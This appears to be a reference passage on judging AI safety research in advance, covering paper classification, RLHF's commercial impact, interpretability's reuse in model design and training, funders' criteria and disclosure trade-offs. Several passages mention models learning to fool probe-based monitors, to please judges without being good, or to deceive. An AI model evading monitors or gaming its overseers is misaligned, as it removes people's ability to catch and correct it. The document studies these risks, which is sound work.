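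Detailed rules for borderline cases put attacks on a language model under safety and attacks on an image classifier under reliability. Research on how models represent and reason about things in general counted as safety, while explanations for people affected by a decision counted as ethics. Truthfulness appears in the name of Silva's reliability class and among Roytburg and Miller's safety keywords, so the two studies could easily differ on how to classify each medical team's work.

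Silva found 4,317 papers that both studies had classified. Roytburg and Miller had counted explainability papers as safety, but Silva lists them separately:

| Roytburg and Miller's label | Papers | Silva: ethics | Silva: safety | Silva: reliability | Silva: general machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2,091 | 81.1% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Safety | 1,882 | 9.6% | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
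| Explainability | 344 | 18.3% | 19.2% | 44.5% | 18.0% |

The two studies' classifications match well for ethics papers but poorly for safety papers. Most of the disagreement is over whether a paper counts as safety or as other machine learning research, rather than whether it counts as safety or ethics. Of the roughly 2,600 papers that both studies placed in either ethics or safety (counting explainability as safety in the first study), about 87% received the same label in both.

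Agreement also varied by conference, from 96.6% at FAccT and 95.3% at AIES, which specialise in the ethics and social effects of AI, to 37.3% at NeurIPS, a general machine-learning conference. The specialist conferences are an easy test because Roytburg and Miller's model accepted more than 90% of the papers there as ethics or safety. It accepted about 7% at NeurIPS, where a classifier has to pick out a small minority from many papers that use similar words.

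The 27.3% figure may even be too high. It comes from Silva's first round of screening, in which the model classified doubtful papers as ethics or safety. In a second round, the model confirmed only 68.8% of all the papers it had first classified as safety.

### Different definitions or mistakes?

Silva's classifier rejected the safety label for about 1,370 of the 1,882 papers and classified about 43% of those as reliability. This is mostly a difference of definition, because Roytburg and Miller deliberately included robustness and reliability in safety. Silva's safety and reliability classes together contain 58.3% of the 1,882 papers.

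A further 44% of the rejected papers were classified as general machine learning. Silva says these papers use safety vocabulary in another sense, and gives the example of conservative reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to be cautious. If so, Roytburg and Miller's model made many mistakes. But Roytburg and Miller trace the field's technical agenda to a 2016 paper whose five problems include safe exploration, which means avoiding dangerous actions while learning. Under that agenda, some papers about cautious agents could reasonably count as safety. The remaining 13% were classified as ethics, where either explanation is possible.

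Silva also gave the same definitions and instructions to a second language model, Gemma 4, which chose the same one of the four classes as the first model for an estimated 95% of papers, with a kappa of 0.85. The two models disagreed much less than the two studies did, which suggests that differences in definitions cause most of the disagreement between the studies.

But two models with the same instructions can make the same mistakes. One of the study's authors examined 30 papers on which the models disagreed about whether to keep them as ethics or safety. The author sided with the main model on 12 and with Gemma on 18, and in all 18 the main model had kept a paper that it should have dropped. Nobody appears to have labelled the 4,317 shared papers by hand, so the exact error rate is unknown.

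The models were less consistent about how central safety was to a paper. They agreed in 85% of cases on whether safety was at least as important as the paper's other goals, but kappa was only 0.46. Silva notes that kappa can be misleadingly low when most answers are the same, and a measure less sensitive to this gave 0.79. The classifiers also saw only titles and abstracts, where authors can make safety look more central by rewriting a few sentences, so sorting papers by topic this way partly measures how authors present their work.

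### How much AI research is about safety?

By Silva's definition, safety research grew from 34 accepted papers in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), and made up 3.1% over the whole period. In Roytburg and Miller's study, papers that matched only safety keywords and passed the language model's check made up 2.8% of the total. The two overall shares are similar, but they come from largely different sets of papers, so neither confirms the other. The studies also covered somewhat different conferences, and Roytburg and Miller had no NeurIPS or ICML papers from 2025, when safety research was at its peak.

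The comparison of shared papers also can't show how many papers Silva counted as safety but Roytburg and Miller left out. Silva's first round placed 3,172 papers in safety, and fewer than 700 of them are among the shared papers. The missing 2025 conferences explain some of this gap, and the keyword filter may also explain some of it.

Growth under a fixed definition is more reliable than the share in any one year, because a classifier that labels too many papers as safety every year can still show a trend. But Silva's rules may exaggerate the growth. They count attacks on language models as safety but not attacks on image classifiers, so a researcher who switched from attacking image classifiers to attacking language models between 2020 and 2025 would be counted as moving into safety without having changed the kind of work they did.

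A share of 6.4% also doesn't mean that the other 93.6% of papers advanced dangerous capabilities. Many are what Ngo calls applications research, which is why he considers some well-known comparisons of the numbers of alignment and capabilities researchers very misleading. Silva's other classes include ethics, reliability, learning theory and scientific applications.

The topics of safety papers are a better guide to how much research addresses catastrophic risk than the total number of papers. Interpretability, red teaming and alignment training made up 72% of Silva's 2,182 confirmed safety papers. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about AI control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. This probably understates the research on those topics, because Silva left out workshops, preprints and company reports, and gave each paper a single main topic.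 But the 6.4% figure doesn't show that catastrophic risk gets plenty of attention, because it includes many papers whose connection with that risk is indirect or disputed.

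## What do human-feedback training and interpretability show about judging research in advance?

Alignment training and interpretability make up much of the safety research that Silva counted, and both are old enough that we can compare early judgements with later effects. People who worried about AI developed human-feedback training, which helped turn language models into a mass-market product. People thought interpretability had few side effects until other researchers began using its findings to design new models.

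### How human-feedback training works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to answer in ways people like, without anyone having to write down what makes an answer good:

1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to give answers scores that predict these choices.
3. The first model writes many more answers, and the training process adjusts it to produce ones that score higher.

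As *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) explains, the reward model is usually a language model modified to output a single number. If it gives answers A and B the scores a and b, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 50%. If the first leads by one point, the chance is 73%, and if it leads by three points, 95%. Developers adjust the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The trained model can then score millions of answers that no person has read.

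### From a safety project to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015 and worked on it at OpenAI from 2017. He wanted to build toward more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other to help people judge answers they couldn't judge alone. Most researchers he spoke to thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so he set out to show that the basic version worked. He considered starting with simulated feedback, but Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him to use feedback from real people.

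The first project went surprisingly well. An attempt with language models in 2017 looked too weak to pursue, but a larger team completed its first language-model project in 2019. Other OpenAI staff later applied the method to products, including ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano's defence of the work, quoted an estimate by the bank UBS that ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

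### How much did it speed up AI?

One critic in that discussion argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. The critic guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities research as an extra $10 billion of investment, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. They also expected the race to make regulation much harder. Another participant thought the two companies might welcome rules that burdened smaller rivals, and that sudden breakthroughs might make the public take the dangers more seriously.

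Christiano thought the $10 billion figure was unreasonable until he learned that the critic was counting total AI investment of $200–500 billion a year, which made the increase only 2–5%. He guessed that the release of ChatGPT brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. The critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because the extra money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment. If a year of safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, then by these guesses the release raised the risk by between 0.02 and 0.3 points.

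Even this range depends on a disputed total. Another participant doubted that the largest companies could spend much more than $50 billion between them in 2023, and $10 billion would be a fifth of that. These figures also concern ChatGPT, and only part of its effect came from RLHF, at least half by the critic's estimate. Christiano made a "wild" guess that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

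Christiano thought the benefits were larger, because more ambitious methods use the same ingredients as RLHF and researchers can learn more from a working system's failures than from arguments about how it might fail. He also thought RLHF made AI more useful without adding much to the capabilities that make it dangerous. He compared avoiding RLHF to lobbying against a better tax code in the hope that more painful taxes would turn the public against taxation.

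Others feared that RLHF would cover up problems, because a model can learn to do things that look good to a judge but aren't good. Christiano answered that researchers could still study models trained without it, and that companies would otherwise hide the same problems with cruder methods. This is a fair reply about ordinary faults, but it doesn't help estimate the benefit of RLHF. Participants in the discussion gave several estimates of the weeks lost, but nobody estimated how much risk the work removed, so they couldn't settle whether it did more good than harm.

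### How soon would others have done it?

Christiano believed that somebody would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially. One participant objected that, if so, his work had achieved nothing, since the safety benefits would have come anyway. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters a lot, and that this is the main effect work has in most of science and engineering. The dispute therefore depends on how much sooner his work made RLHF available, and on what companies would have used in the meantime.

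Christiano expected them to use supervised learning, in which a model imitates examples of good answers, and thought ChatGPT would have been about as successful with it. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, trained with supervised learning, and text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF, allow a rough comparison, and the tests he had seen showed a real but modest difference. He credited ChatGPT's success mainly to its convenient chat interface and to the public not knowing how good language models had become. One user disagreed because text-davinci-002 had done poorly in the user's small Turing tests, and ChatGPT seemed much better on its first day.

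The comparison is weaker than it looks. According to participants who had checked OpenAI's documentation, OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on answers that human reviewers had rated highly, so it used human feedback too and lacked only the reinforcement learning. OpenAI also warned that its models might have been trained on different data. Average quality may also be the wrong measure. One participant suspected that RLHF did more to prevent bad answers than to improve good ones, which would matter a great deal to a company worried about its reputation.

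Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023, seemed to support this suspicion. It became notorious for hostile replies, and the critic took it as an example of what companies get without RLHF. But outsiders were guessing about how Microsoft had trained it. Sydney also repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not, so Microsoft may simply have trained it badly.

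The critic's better evidence was that when ChatGPT came out, no other company focused on capabilities had RLHF in place, apart from Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. Christiano named John Schulman, whose team he thought had built ChatGPT, and said he believed Schulman would have done something equally good without him. The critic replied that Schulman also cared about safety and so wasn't an independent example. Nobody named a team that had developed RLHF without ties to OpenAI or concern about safety. So the head start was probably longer than a few months, but any specific length would be a guess.

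The critic also recalled an earlier conversation in which Christiano doubted that a lack of RLHF was holding back AI products, because if it were, more capabilities researchers would have been working on RLHF. The critic admitted that this memory might be wrong. If it's right, Christiano's argument failed because he assumed that a crowded field would already have noticed any profitable idea.

Some forecasts from before ChatGPT were right about the direction, such as Critch's 2020 warning that companies would use preference learning to sell things. In 2022, Hendrycks wrote that learning people's preferences about tasks has "obvious externalities", but OpenAI was already using human feedback to train language models by then, so he was partly describing the present. Neither Critch nor Hendrycks predicted how large the effects would be or when they would occur.

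### What interpretability tries to do

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that people "grow" AI models rather than design them. Developers don't write a language model's abilities into it line by line. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a model is doing, and how, from the numbers inside it instead of from its answers.

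One tool is the probe, a small classifier used to detect a concept in a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. A probe might be trained to detect when the model is processing a false statement. Other researchers trace mechanisms. In 2022, a team at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it then. If a story has already mentioned Dr Okafor, an induction head makes "Okafor" more likely after the next "Dr".

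Hendrycks thought in 2022 that interpretability work had no effect on capabilities research, because its "insights" had not helped anyone improve a model. Models had generally become harder to understand as they became more accurate, and many ways of making them easier to understand also made them less capable. He made an exception for broader efforts to understand models, such as studies of how capability grows with size. His judgement was about the field at that time, and it was out of date by the end of the year.

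### From induction heads to H3

*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) presented H3, a component for building faster language models. Most language models are transformers, which use attention to compare every token in a text with the others, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. State space models instead carry forward a running summary, so twice as much text takes only slightly more than twice the work, but they were worse than transformers at language.

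To find out why, Fu and colleagues used two artificial tasks that the Anthropic team had linked to transformers' ability to learn from examples in a prompt. In the induction-head task, a model must recall what followed a special symbol. In associative recall, it is given pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", followed by another "a", and should output "2". Older state space models did poorly on both tasks. H3 adds ways to store recent tokens and compare them with later ones.

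They then measured language models' perplexity on ordinary web text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Design | Induction-head task | Associative recall | Perplexity alone | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state space) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | not reported |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
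| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Attention (transformer) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 20.6 | does not apply |

This is a documented case of an interpretability finding shaping a model's architecture, but it is less clear how much the finding contributed. Without attention layers, H3 was 3 points better than Gated State Spaces and nearly matched the transformer. But Fu and colleagues scaled up hybrid versions, with two attention layers, to 2.7 billion parameters. With those layers added, Gated State Spaces came within 0.2 points of H3 despite its poor results on the recall tasks. The hybrids could generate text 2.4 times faster than transformers, but the speed comes from the state space approach, which is older than the work on induction heads.

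A 2023 paper on Hyena, another alternative to attention, built on H3, and its acknowledgments include researchers who had studied the mechanisms inside transformers. *Zoology* (2023), about how well efficient language models recall information, cites H3, Hyena and the induction-heads paper. These citations show that the ideas spread, but not how much later researchers needed them.

### Should researchers publish what they find?

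Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, supported interpretability research but argued in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023) that there were reasons to keep some of it private. He suggested that people committed to not using the results to advance capabilities could share them freely among themselves. Interpretability researchers discussed the case of H3 as part of a wider debate in April 2023.

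Supporters of publishing argued that alignment is probably too hard for a few small groups to solve, that published work attracts criticism and newcomers, and that academics need papers for their careers. One researcher thought secrecy would damage a young field, and that it was better for capabilities researchers to move into interpretability than to stay in capabilities work.

Some researchers countered that the field's harmless record might show only that its methods didn't work well yet. A tool that can reveal why a model deceives people can probably also reveal why it reasons badly, so better tools would help both safety and capabilities. One participant guessed that reliable alignment would require understanding language models well enough to write one roughly as good as GPT-2 by hand. Anyone who understood that much could probably build far better ones. Most of a field's impact also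 comes from a few findings, so a series of harmless papers gives little assurance that the next one will be harmless.

The debaters also disagreed about who would benefit more from a new finding. A pessimist argued that capabilities work would benefit most because it is easier and employs more people, and recommended studying only narrow questions such as what a model values. Another researcher replied that if there are already many ways to improve capabilities, one more adds little, while a single workable approach to alignment could be hugely valuable. The reply holds if alignment researchers can use the finding. In 2023, neither side could point to many examples of interpretability improving alignment.

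One proposed compromise was to show risky work to a few trusted people first and publish the rest. Under this proposal, new ideas about how networks function counted as the riskiest work, and probes were among the safer subjects because a tool for detecting something seldom leads to a new architecture.

### Probes become a training tool

Much interpretability research continued to be public. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) set out an agenda with contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities. The possible uses they list for the field include improving how developers train and run models. Later that year, *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* combined interpretability with RLHF. Its reward model breaks its activations into features that people can interpret, so they can trace a score to a few of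 them.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used the "safer" tool as a source of rewards for training the language model Gemma-3-12B-IT to make fewer false statements. Checking every claim in a long answer is expensive because it takes a strong model that can search the web. So the researchers had one such model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, label a set of examples, then trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict its labels.

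One probe finds factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false. Gemma then has to maintain, retract or correct each suspect claim. Further probes predict whether a retraction or correction solves the problem, and Gemma is rewarded based on these predictions. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 on computing rewards for 300 training steps and estimated that using Gemini instead of the probes would have cost $344,000.

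The complete system made 58% fewer false statements. Ten percentage points of this came from the trained model making fewer mistakes before any correction. Another 13 came from fixing individual statements, and 35 came from placing the corrections in the answer as Gemma wrote it, which led to fewer false statements in the rest of the answer. The monitoring probes caught only 56% of the trained model's false statements, and Gemma handled 42% of those badly. Gemini also graded the final results, so any systematic error in its grading could affect both the training and the test.

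General capability hardly changed. Across ten standard benchmarks, the differences ranged from a loss of 2.0 points on MMLU to a gain of 1.0 on GPQA. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, so it didn't improve by saying less. By Hendrycks and Mazeika's two measurements, this is close to an ideal safety result.

Those measurements don't cover what other people could do with the method, which offers cheap rewards for tasks that are hard to check. Prasad and colleagues next want to use it to reduce sycophancy and to make a model's code or reasoning more concise without hurting performance. The second use would make capable models cheaper to run. RLHF also began as a way to teach goals that nobody could specify, and its generality made it commercially valuable.

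### Does training on a probe ruin the probe?

A model trained on a monitor's verdicts may learn to fool the monitor. *Goodfire and training on interpretability* (2026) criticises Goodfire, the company behind the experiment, for taking this risk, and argues that optimising against any interpretability technique eventually degrades it. This could be serious, because people may need the same technique to catch a deceptive model.

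Prasad and colleagues tried to prevent this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which the training could not alter. They found that Gemma learned to correct itself rather than evade the probes, and that the probes could still identify good corrections when applied to the trained model. They accept that this might change with more training. Their results also suggest a more cautious option, which is to monitor and correct the original model without training it on probes. This reduced false statements by about 31%, more than half of the full improvement.

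Goodfire's *Intentional design* (2026) describes the company's larger ambition to predict what a model would learn from each piece of data and then change what it learns. The company raised $150 million from investors at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* (2026), an interview with two of Goodfire's leaders.

Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, defends such research in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* (2026). He doesn't know whether using internals to train the most advanced models would do more good than harm, but thinks it would be a mistake not to find out. He sees little immediate danger because leading companies would have to rebuild highly optimised training systems, and he would be very surprised if they did so soon. Large savings could lead them to do so sooner than he expects.

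### Answering the sheet at the start

Nobody completed an x-risk sheet when either area began, as the sheet dates from 2022. The answers to questions 9 to 14 in these tables are this reference's own exercise, written in 2026 with knowledge of the results. For RLHF, the starting point is OpenAI's first project in 2017:

| Question | A plausible answer in 2017 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 9. Safety more than capability? | It teaches goals that people recognise but can't specify, and isn't meant to add abilities | It did teach such goals, and it also made language models easier to sell |
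| 10. How could it do harm? | Companies could use it to make more attractive products | They did, but the size of the effect is still in dispute |
| 11. General tasks | Tick: the first experiments used video games and simulated robots, common subjects of capabilities research | Developers extended it to summaries, questions and code |
| 12. General goals | Tick: a system that learns from approval learns to be helpful | Helpfulness became a selling point |
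| 13. Correlation with general aptitude | Unclear: pleasing a judge isn't an academic skill, but clever answers please more | Scores on MT-Bench, which rewards answers people prefer, rose with general capability |
| 14. Safety via capabilities | Tick: safety would improve along with reinforcement learning | The same training served safety and usefulness |

For interpretability, it is the work on induction heads in 2022:

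| Question | A plausible answer in early 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 9. Safety more than capability? | It explains existing models and leaves them unchanged | This was true of the study, but not of what others built with it |
| 10. How could it do harm? | Knowing how transformers recall text could help someone design a better architecture | Fu and colleagues used it this way within the year |
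| 11. General tasks | Empty: few capabilities researchers looked inside models | The recall tasks became targets for designers of efficient models |
| 12. General goals | Empty, though a cautious author might tick it for efficiency | H3 hybrids generated text faster than transformers |
| 13. Correlation with general aptitude | Empty | No relevant evidence |
| 14. Safety via capabilities | Empty, unless "the study of AI" counts | Prasad and colleagues improved truthfulness with little change in capability |

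The sheet puts the two areas in the right order. RLHF gets at least three ticks and interpretability gets none from most authors, and RLHF has had the larger commercial effect so far. But this is weak evidence that the sheet can predict such effects, because Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote question 12 after OpenAI had trained language models on human feedback. The question's list of general goals includes "helpfulness" and "executing clear instructions", and someone writing such a list in 2017 might have left out both.

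Question 14 is also ambiguous. It asks whether work advances safety along with "other capabilities or the study of AI", and interpretability is by definition a study of AI. But Hendrycks and Mazeika left the box empty on all their example sheets, including the one for Neural Cleanse, which examines the inside of a model for hidden triggers.

Question 10 does best, because authors could have named the right danger in both cases. But it requires every author to name a danger, so a hundred other papers would have described dangers that never materialised. A funder reading all the answers in advance could not have told which dangers to worry about.

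### What the forecasts missed

The largest errors concern what other people did with the research, which for RLHF meant adopting it unexpectedly. If Christiano is right about ChatGPT's success, much of the effect came from offering a free chat interface and from the public's misjudgment of what language models could already do. An assessor in 2017 couldn't have learned about either from a paper on training agents to play video games.

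Much of the money that ChatGPT attracted paid for larger models and more computing power. The sheet has no question about investment, although a careful author could mention it under question 10.

Assessors of interpretability research overlooked how its findings could be reused. They considered how a finding would affect the model under study, which it usually doesn't. Induction heads influenced an architecture within a year. Probes, in use since at least 2017, took much longer to become a source of rewards, and the people who put them among the safer subjects had judged them by their usual purpose. One participant in the 2023 debate did anticipate such reuse, suggesting that interpretability might assist RLHF and would easily improve both capabilities and alignment.

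An assessment therefore needs to state the period it covers. The claim that interpretability had no effect on capabilities was reasonable as of mid-2022 and doubtful by the end of that year, and it may look worse by 2030. Five years passed between the first RLHF project and ChatGPT, so a review after two years would have found very little effect.

### Why two famous cases can't give an error rate

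People still discuss RLHF because it changed the industry, and they discuss induction heads partly because H3 made them a rare example of a side effect. Choosing cases this way exaggerates how often assessors overlook something important. Suppose assessors declare 900 safety papers free of serious side effects and are wrong about nine, an error rate of 1%. If only those nine papers become famous, anyone who looks up the famous cases will find that the assessors were wrong every time.

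The choice of cases can also hide mistakes. Outsiders can't tell whether keeping a dangerous finding private prevented any harm, and nobody will write about a worthless safety paper that had no side effects. Human-feedback training and interpretability are also not fully independent cases, because researchers now use interpretability to build reward models. In a fair test, assessors would record predictions about randomly chosen papers before anyone knew the outcomes. The test would have to run for at least five years, the time RLHF took to reach the public.

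## Who uses such assessments to decide what is funded, published or carried out?

Funders and conference organisers decide on most proposals and papers within months, so they can't wait five years to find out whether a forecast was right. People who review research before it starts have even less information. Many of these funders, organisers and reviewers now ask about risks or side effects. A question is easy to add to a form, so better evidence that they use the answers would be a case where one changed what somebody funded, published or did.

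### What funders ask applicants

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Assessment Criteria* cover all three of an assessor's estimates. Reviewers consider how important a project's results would be for society, whether the project might do harm, "such as contributing to development of more dangerous systems", and how likely it is that very similar work would happen soon anyway. Proposals with high commercial value tend to score worse on the last question.

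The Cooperative AI Foundation asks about harm because the skills that help agents cooperate can also be used against others. An agent that understands others well can deceive them, and one that can commit to a promise can also commit to a threat. The foundation therefore wants differential progress within cooperative AI, so that skills that improve welfare in many settings advance faster than skills that are equally useful for manipulation.

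Some funders exclude certain kinds of work instead of scoring them. The National Science Foundation's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a $20 million US government programme with two philanthropic partners, excluded proposals that would increase safety "primarily as a downstream effect" of better performance on standard measures such as accuracy. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a 2026 call for research on large populations of AI agents, excludes projects whose main result is a system that does a task better and whose safety analysis is secondary, "regardless of framing". It also excludes commercial products, because the money is for "work that markets would not otherwise do".

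These rules catch capabilities work that applicants describe as safety work. They are less likely to catch the side effects of real safety work, because reviewers look at a project's main contribution. For example, OpenAI's first project on human feedback had a safety purpose, and a reviewer in 2017 might well have approved it.

In the same year, Schmidt Sciences ran a larger call on the science of trustworthy AI, with grants of up to $5 million or more. Applicants needed a "plausible argument" that success would meaningfully reduce risks from frontier AI. None of the six considerations for choosing between applicants concerned capabilities, so this call, unlike the smaller one, did not require them to think about side effects.

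The UK government took a similar approach. AISI's *How to apply* lists five criteria for its Alignment Project: relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the quality of the team. According to *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the project had £15 million to distribute, and companies could receive venture capital in exchange for a share of the business. Those investors gain if a safety method sells well, whereas the Cooperative AI Foundation would probably mark down a proposal for a method likely to do so.

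AISI does ask about the baseline in another scheme, the Challenge Fund. On its *Grants* page, it asks for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". This question is narrower than the Cooperative AI Foundation's, because a team may be unable to start without a grant even though a rival with other funding is about to publish the same result.

The AI company Thinking Machines awards its *Safety Research Grants* using four criteria, none of which concerns capabilities. One favours methods that others can easily apply in many settings. Developers are more likely to adopt safeguards like this, but generality also made human feedback commercially valuable.

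### Have the questions changed any grants?

Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving, has applied judgements about research through eligibility rules. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas and had no general criterion on capabilities. But in the area on jailbreaks, its *TAIS RFP* (2025) accepted only proposals about "competent violations", in which a model skilfully pursues a goal that its developer tried to forbid. The funder excluded hallucinations and honest mistakes because it expected these to fade as developers made models more capable. For example, a project to teach a medical model to say "I don't know" would not have qualified in that area.

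The same reasoning led Ren and colleagues to favour problems that scale won't fix, and here it determined who could apply. Funders also use assessments of whole research areas when they choose topics. Schmidt Sciences names ARCHES among the earlier works behind its multi-agent call. Open Philanthropy, however, acknowledged that its list leaned towards areas its staff already knew, and did not present the list as a ranking of the kind the 2025 expert survey produced.

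According to ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process*, the fund, which specialises in reducing risks from AI, tries to screen out grants that could do serious harm. It is particularly worried about "significantly faster AI progress" and safetywashing. None of these funders appears to publish a list of applications it rejected for such reasons, so outsiders can't tell how often the rules affect funding decisions.

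The best evidence that early questions can change a project comes from Stanford, where researchers could not receive money from a major AI grant programme until they had discussed the social risks of their proposal with a panel. *Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein et al., 2021) reports that the panel considered 41 proposals in its first year, and that 58% of the researchers who answered a survey thought the process had influenced the design of their project. This influence is self-reported, and the panel mostly raised issues such as harm to minority groups and dual use, not extinction. Still, researchers had a reason to answer the panel properly because it could delay their funding.

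Guest and colleagues recommend something similar for governments and foundations. They want outside experts to examine proposed alignment work and a formal red team to argue that the project would backfire. They also point out that a funder with more money will run out of projects that reduce risk without making AI much more useful, and will then have to accept projects with a less favourable balance or leave money unspent. A panel can take this into account in a way that a fixed rule can't.

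### A prize for safety benchmarks

In 2024, the Center for AI Safety's *SafeBench competition announcement* offered $250,000 in prizes for new safety benchmarks, funded by Schmidt Sciences. Entries had to "clearly delineate safety and capabilities", so that the prize would not also encourage general progress. Entrants had to make their code and data public by default, but the organisers would decide case by case whether to release data from entries that dealt with dangerous capabilities.

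A competition for AI safety benchmarks received nearly a hundred entries and awarded eight prizes. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter issue *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*, judges considered how clearly a benchmark assessed safety, how much good would come from progress on it, and how easy it was to use.

One of the three first prizes went to Cybench, which tests how well language models can hack. A higher score means a model is better at hacking, so it would be bad for safety if developers competed for the highest score. The prize makes sense if people use Cybench only as a diagnostic test, but the rules can't stop a developer from using it as a target.

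### Impact statements at conferences

NeurIPS tried the broadest experiment in 2020, when it told authors to include a statement of their work's broader impact, covering both good and bad consequences for society. The programme chairs reported in *What we learned from NeurIPS 2020 reviewing process* that about 9% of submissions had no such section and that a typical one ran to around 170 words. Separately, ethics reviewers examined thirteen of the roughly 9,500 submissions. The chairs rejected four on ethical grounds and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes, such as removing a dataset or discussing risks more clearly.

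Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read 300 of the statements for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*. Some authors described specific harms to particular people. Others wrote in general terms, or discussed consequences for fellow researchers, such as faster training, rather than for society. The quality of a statement rarely had any consequences for its author. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2022) collected the statements from all the accepted papers for *AI Ethics Statements*, and concluded that authors needed clearer guidance and better incentives.

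NeurIPS replaced its impact statement with a checklist in 2021. In the 2025 version, authors must say whether their paper discusses positive and negative effects on society, and whether they have safeguards for releasing data or models that people could easily misuse. The organisers reject papers without a checklist, but authors may answer "no" if they give a reason. ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, has required an impact statement since 2024. Authors who see nothing worth highlighting can use a sentence supplied in the template.

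Neither conference asks whether a paper improves safety more than capabilities, or how it might affect catastrophic risk. The x-risk sheet includes both questions, but its use never became routine. For the great majority of papers, the impact statement has had no effect on whether they were published.

### When does publishing help defenders more than attackers?

It has long been usual in computer security to tell a program's manufacturer about a flaw, wait for a repair, and then publish the flaw. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, 2020) examines whether AI researchers should copy this preference for openness. Its model compares how much a publication helps people who want to do harm with how much it helps people who want to prevent it.

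Attackers gain little from publication if they would soon have learned the same thing anyway or lack the skill to use it. Defenders gain more if publication brings many people to work on a solution, a good solution exists, and it can spread quickly. Disclosing a software flaw often meets all three conditions, because a manufacturer can repair millions of computers with one update. Publishing AI research often meets them less well. For example, if a paper makes it easier to write convincing propaganda, no similar update can protect readers from it.

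A simplified calculation shows how much the speed of the remedy matters. Suppose an attack would cause 100 units of damage a year if every attacker knew about it, and the few who already know cause 20. Over three years, secrecy would cost 60 units if nobody fixed the problem. Publication would cost about 8 if defenders fixed it within a month, but 200 if they took two years. Publication is the better choice when

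T < q × H

where T is the time defenders need after publication, q is the share of the damage that attackers would do anyway, and H is the period under consideration. Here q × H is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 years, or about seven months.

Researchers can sometimes do better than either choice by telling only the people who can fix the problem. In the same example, the loss would be fewer than 2 units if the repair took a month and 40 if it took two years. This works only if such people exist, researchers know who they are, and the finding stays secret. Guest and colleagues suggest that national AI safety institutes could pass dual-use alignment findings between groups that work on reducing risk.

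### Results that researchers held back

OpenAI made the best-known attempt at withholding in February 2019, when it announced the language model GPT-2 but released only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full model for spam and disinformation. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. But by August two other researchers had built and released a model of the same size, using about $50,000 worth of computing, so the decision kept a comparable model from attackers for only about six months.

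On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld findings with much more obvious uses for an attacker. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they announced that each, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, did not name the algorithms, and are keeping their methods secret.

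Shevlane and Dafoe's considerations separate the two cases from an ordinary software flaw:

| Consideration | Ordinary software flaw | GPT-2, 2019 | Weaknesses in cryptography, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | often | yes, within about six months | perhaps soon, since two companies found weaknesses separately |
| Could they use it? | easily, if someone publishes working code | easily with the finished model, less so from the paper | unclear, though the companies see no immediate threat to the public |
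| Does a remedy exist? | usually | only in part, such as software that detects machine-written text | yes, because the weaknesses don't affect the newer US post-quantum standards |
| How fast can it spread? | days to months | slowly, since readers have to become more sceptical | slowly, since many organisations must replace old systems |

The case for secrecy is strongest in the last column, where a remedy exists but will take time to install. Anthropic and OpenAI don't plan to finish switching to the newer standards until the first half of 2027. Even their announcement revealed to anyone with a strong enough model that a search for such weaknesses can succeed, but it also gave defenders a reason to hurry.

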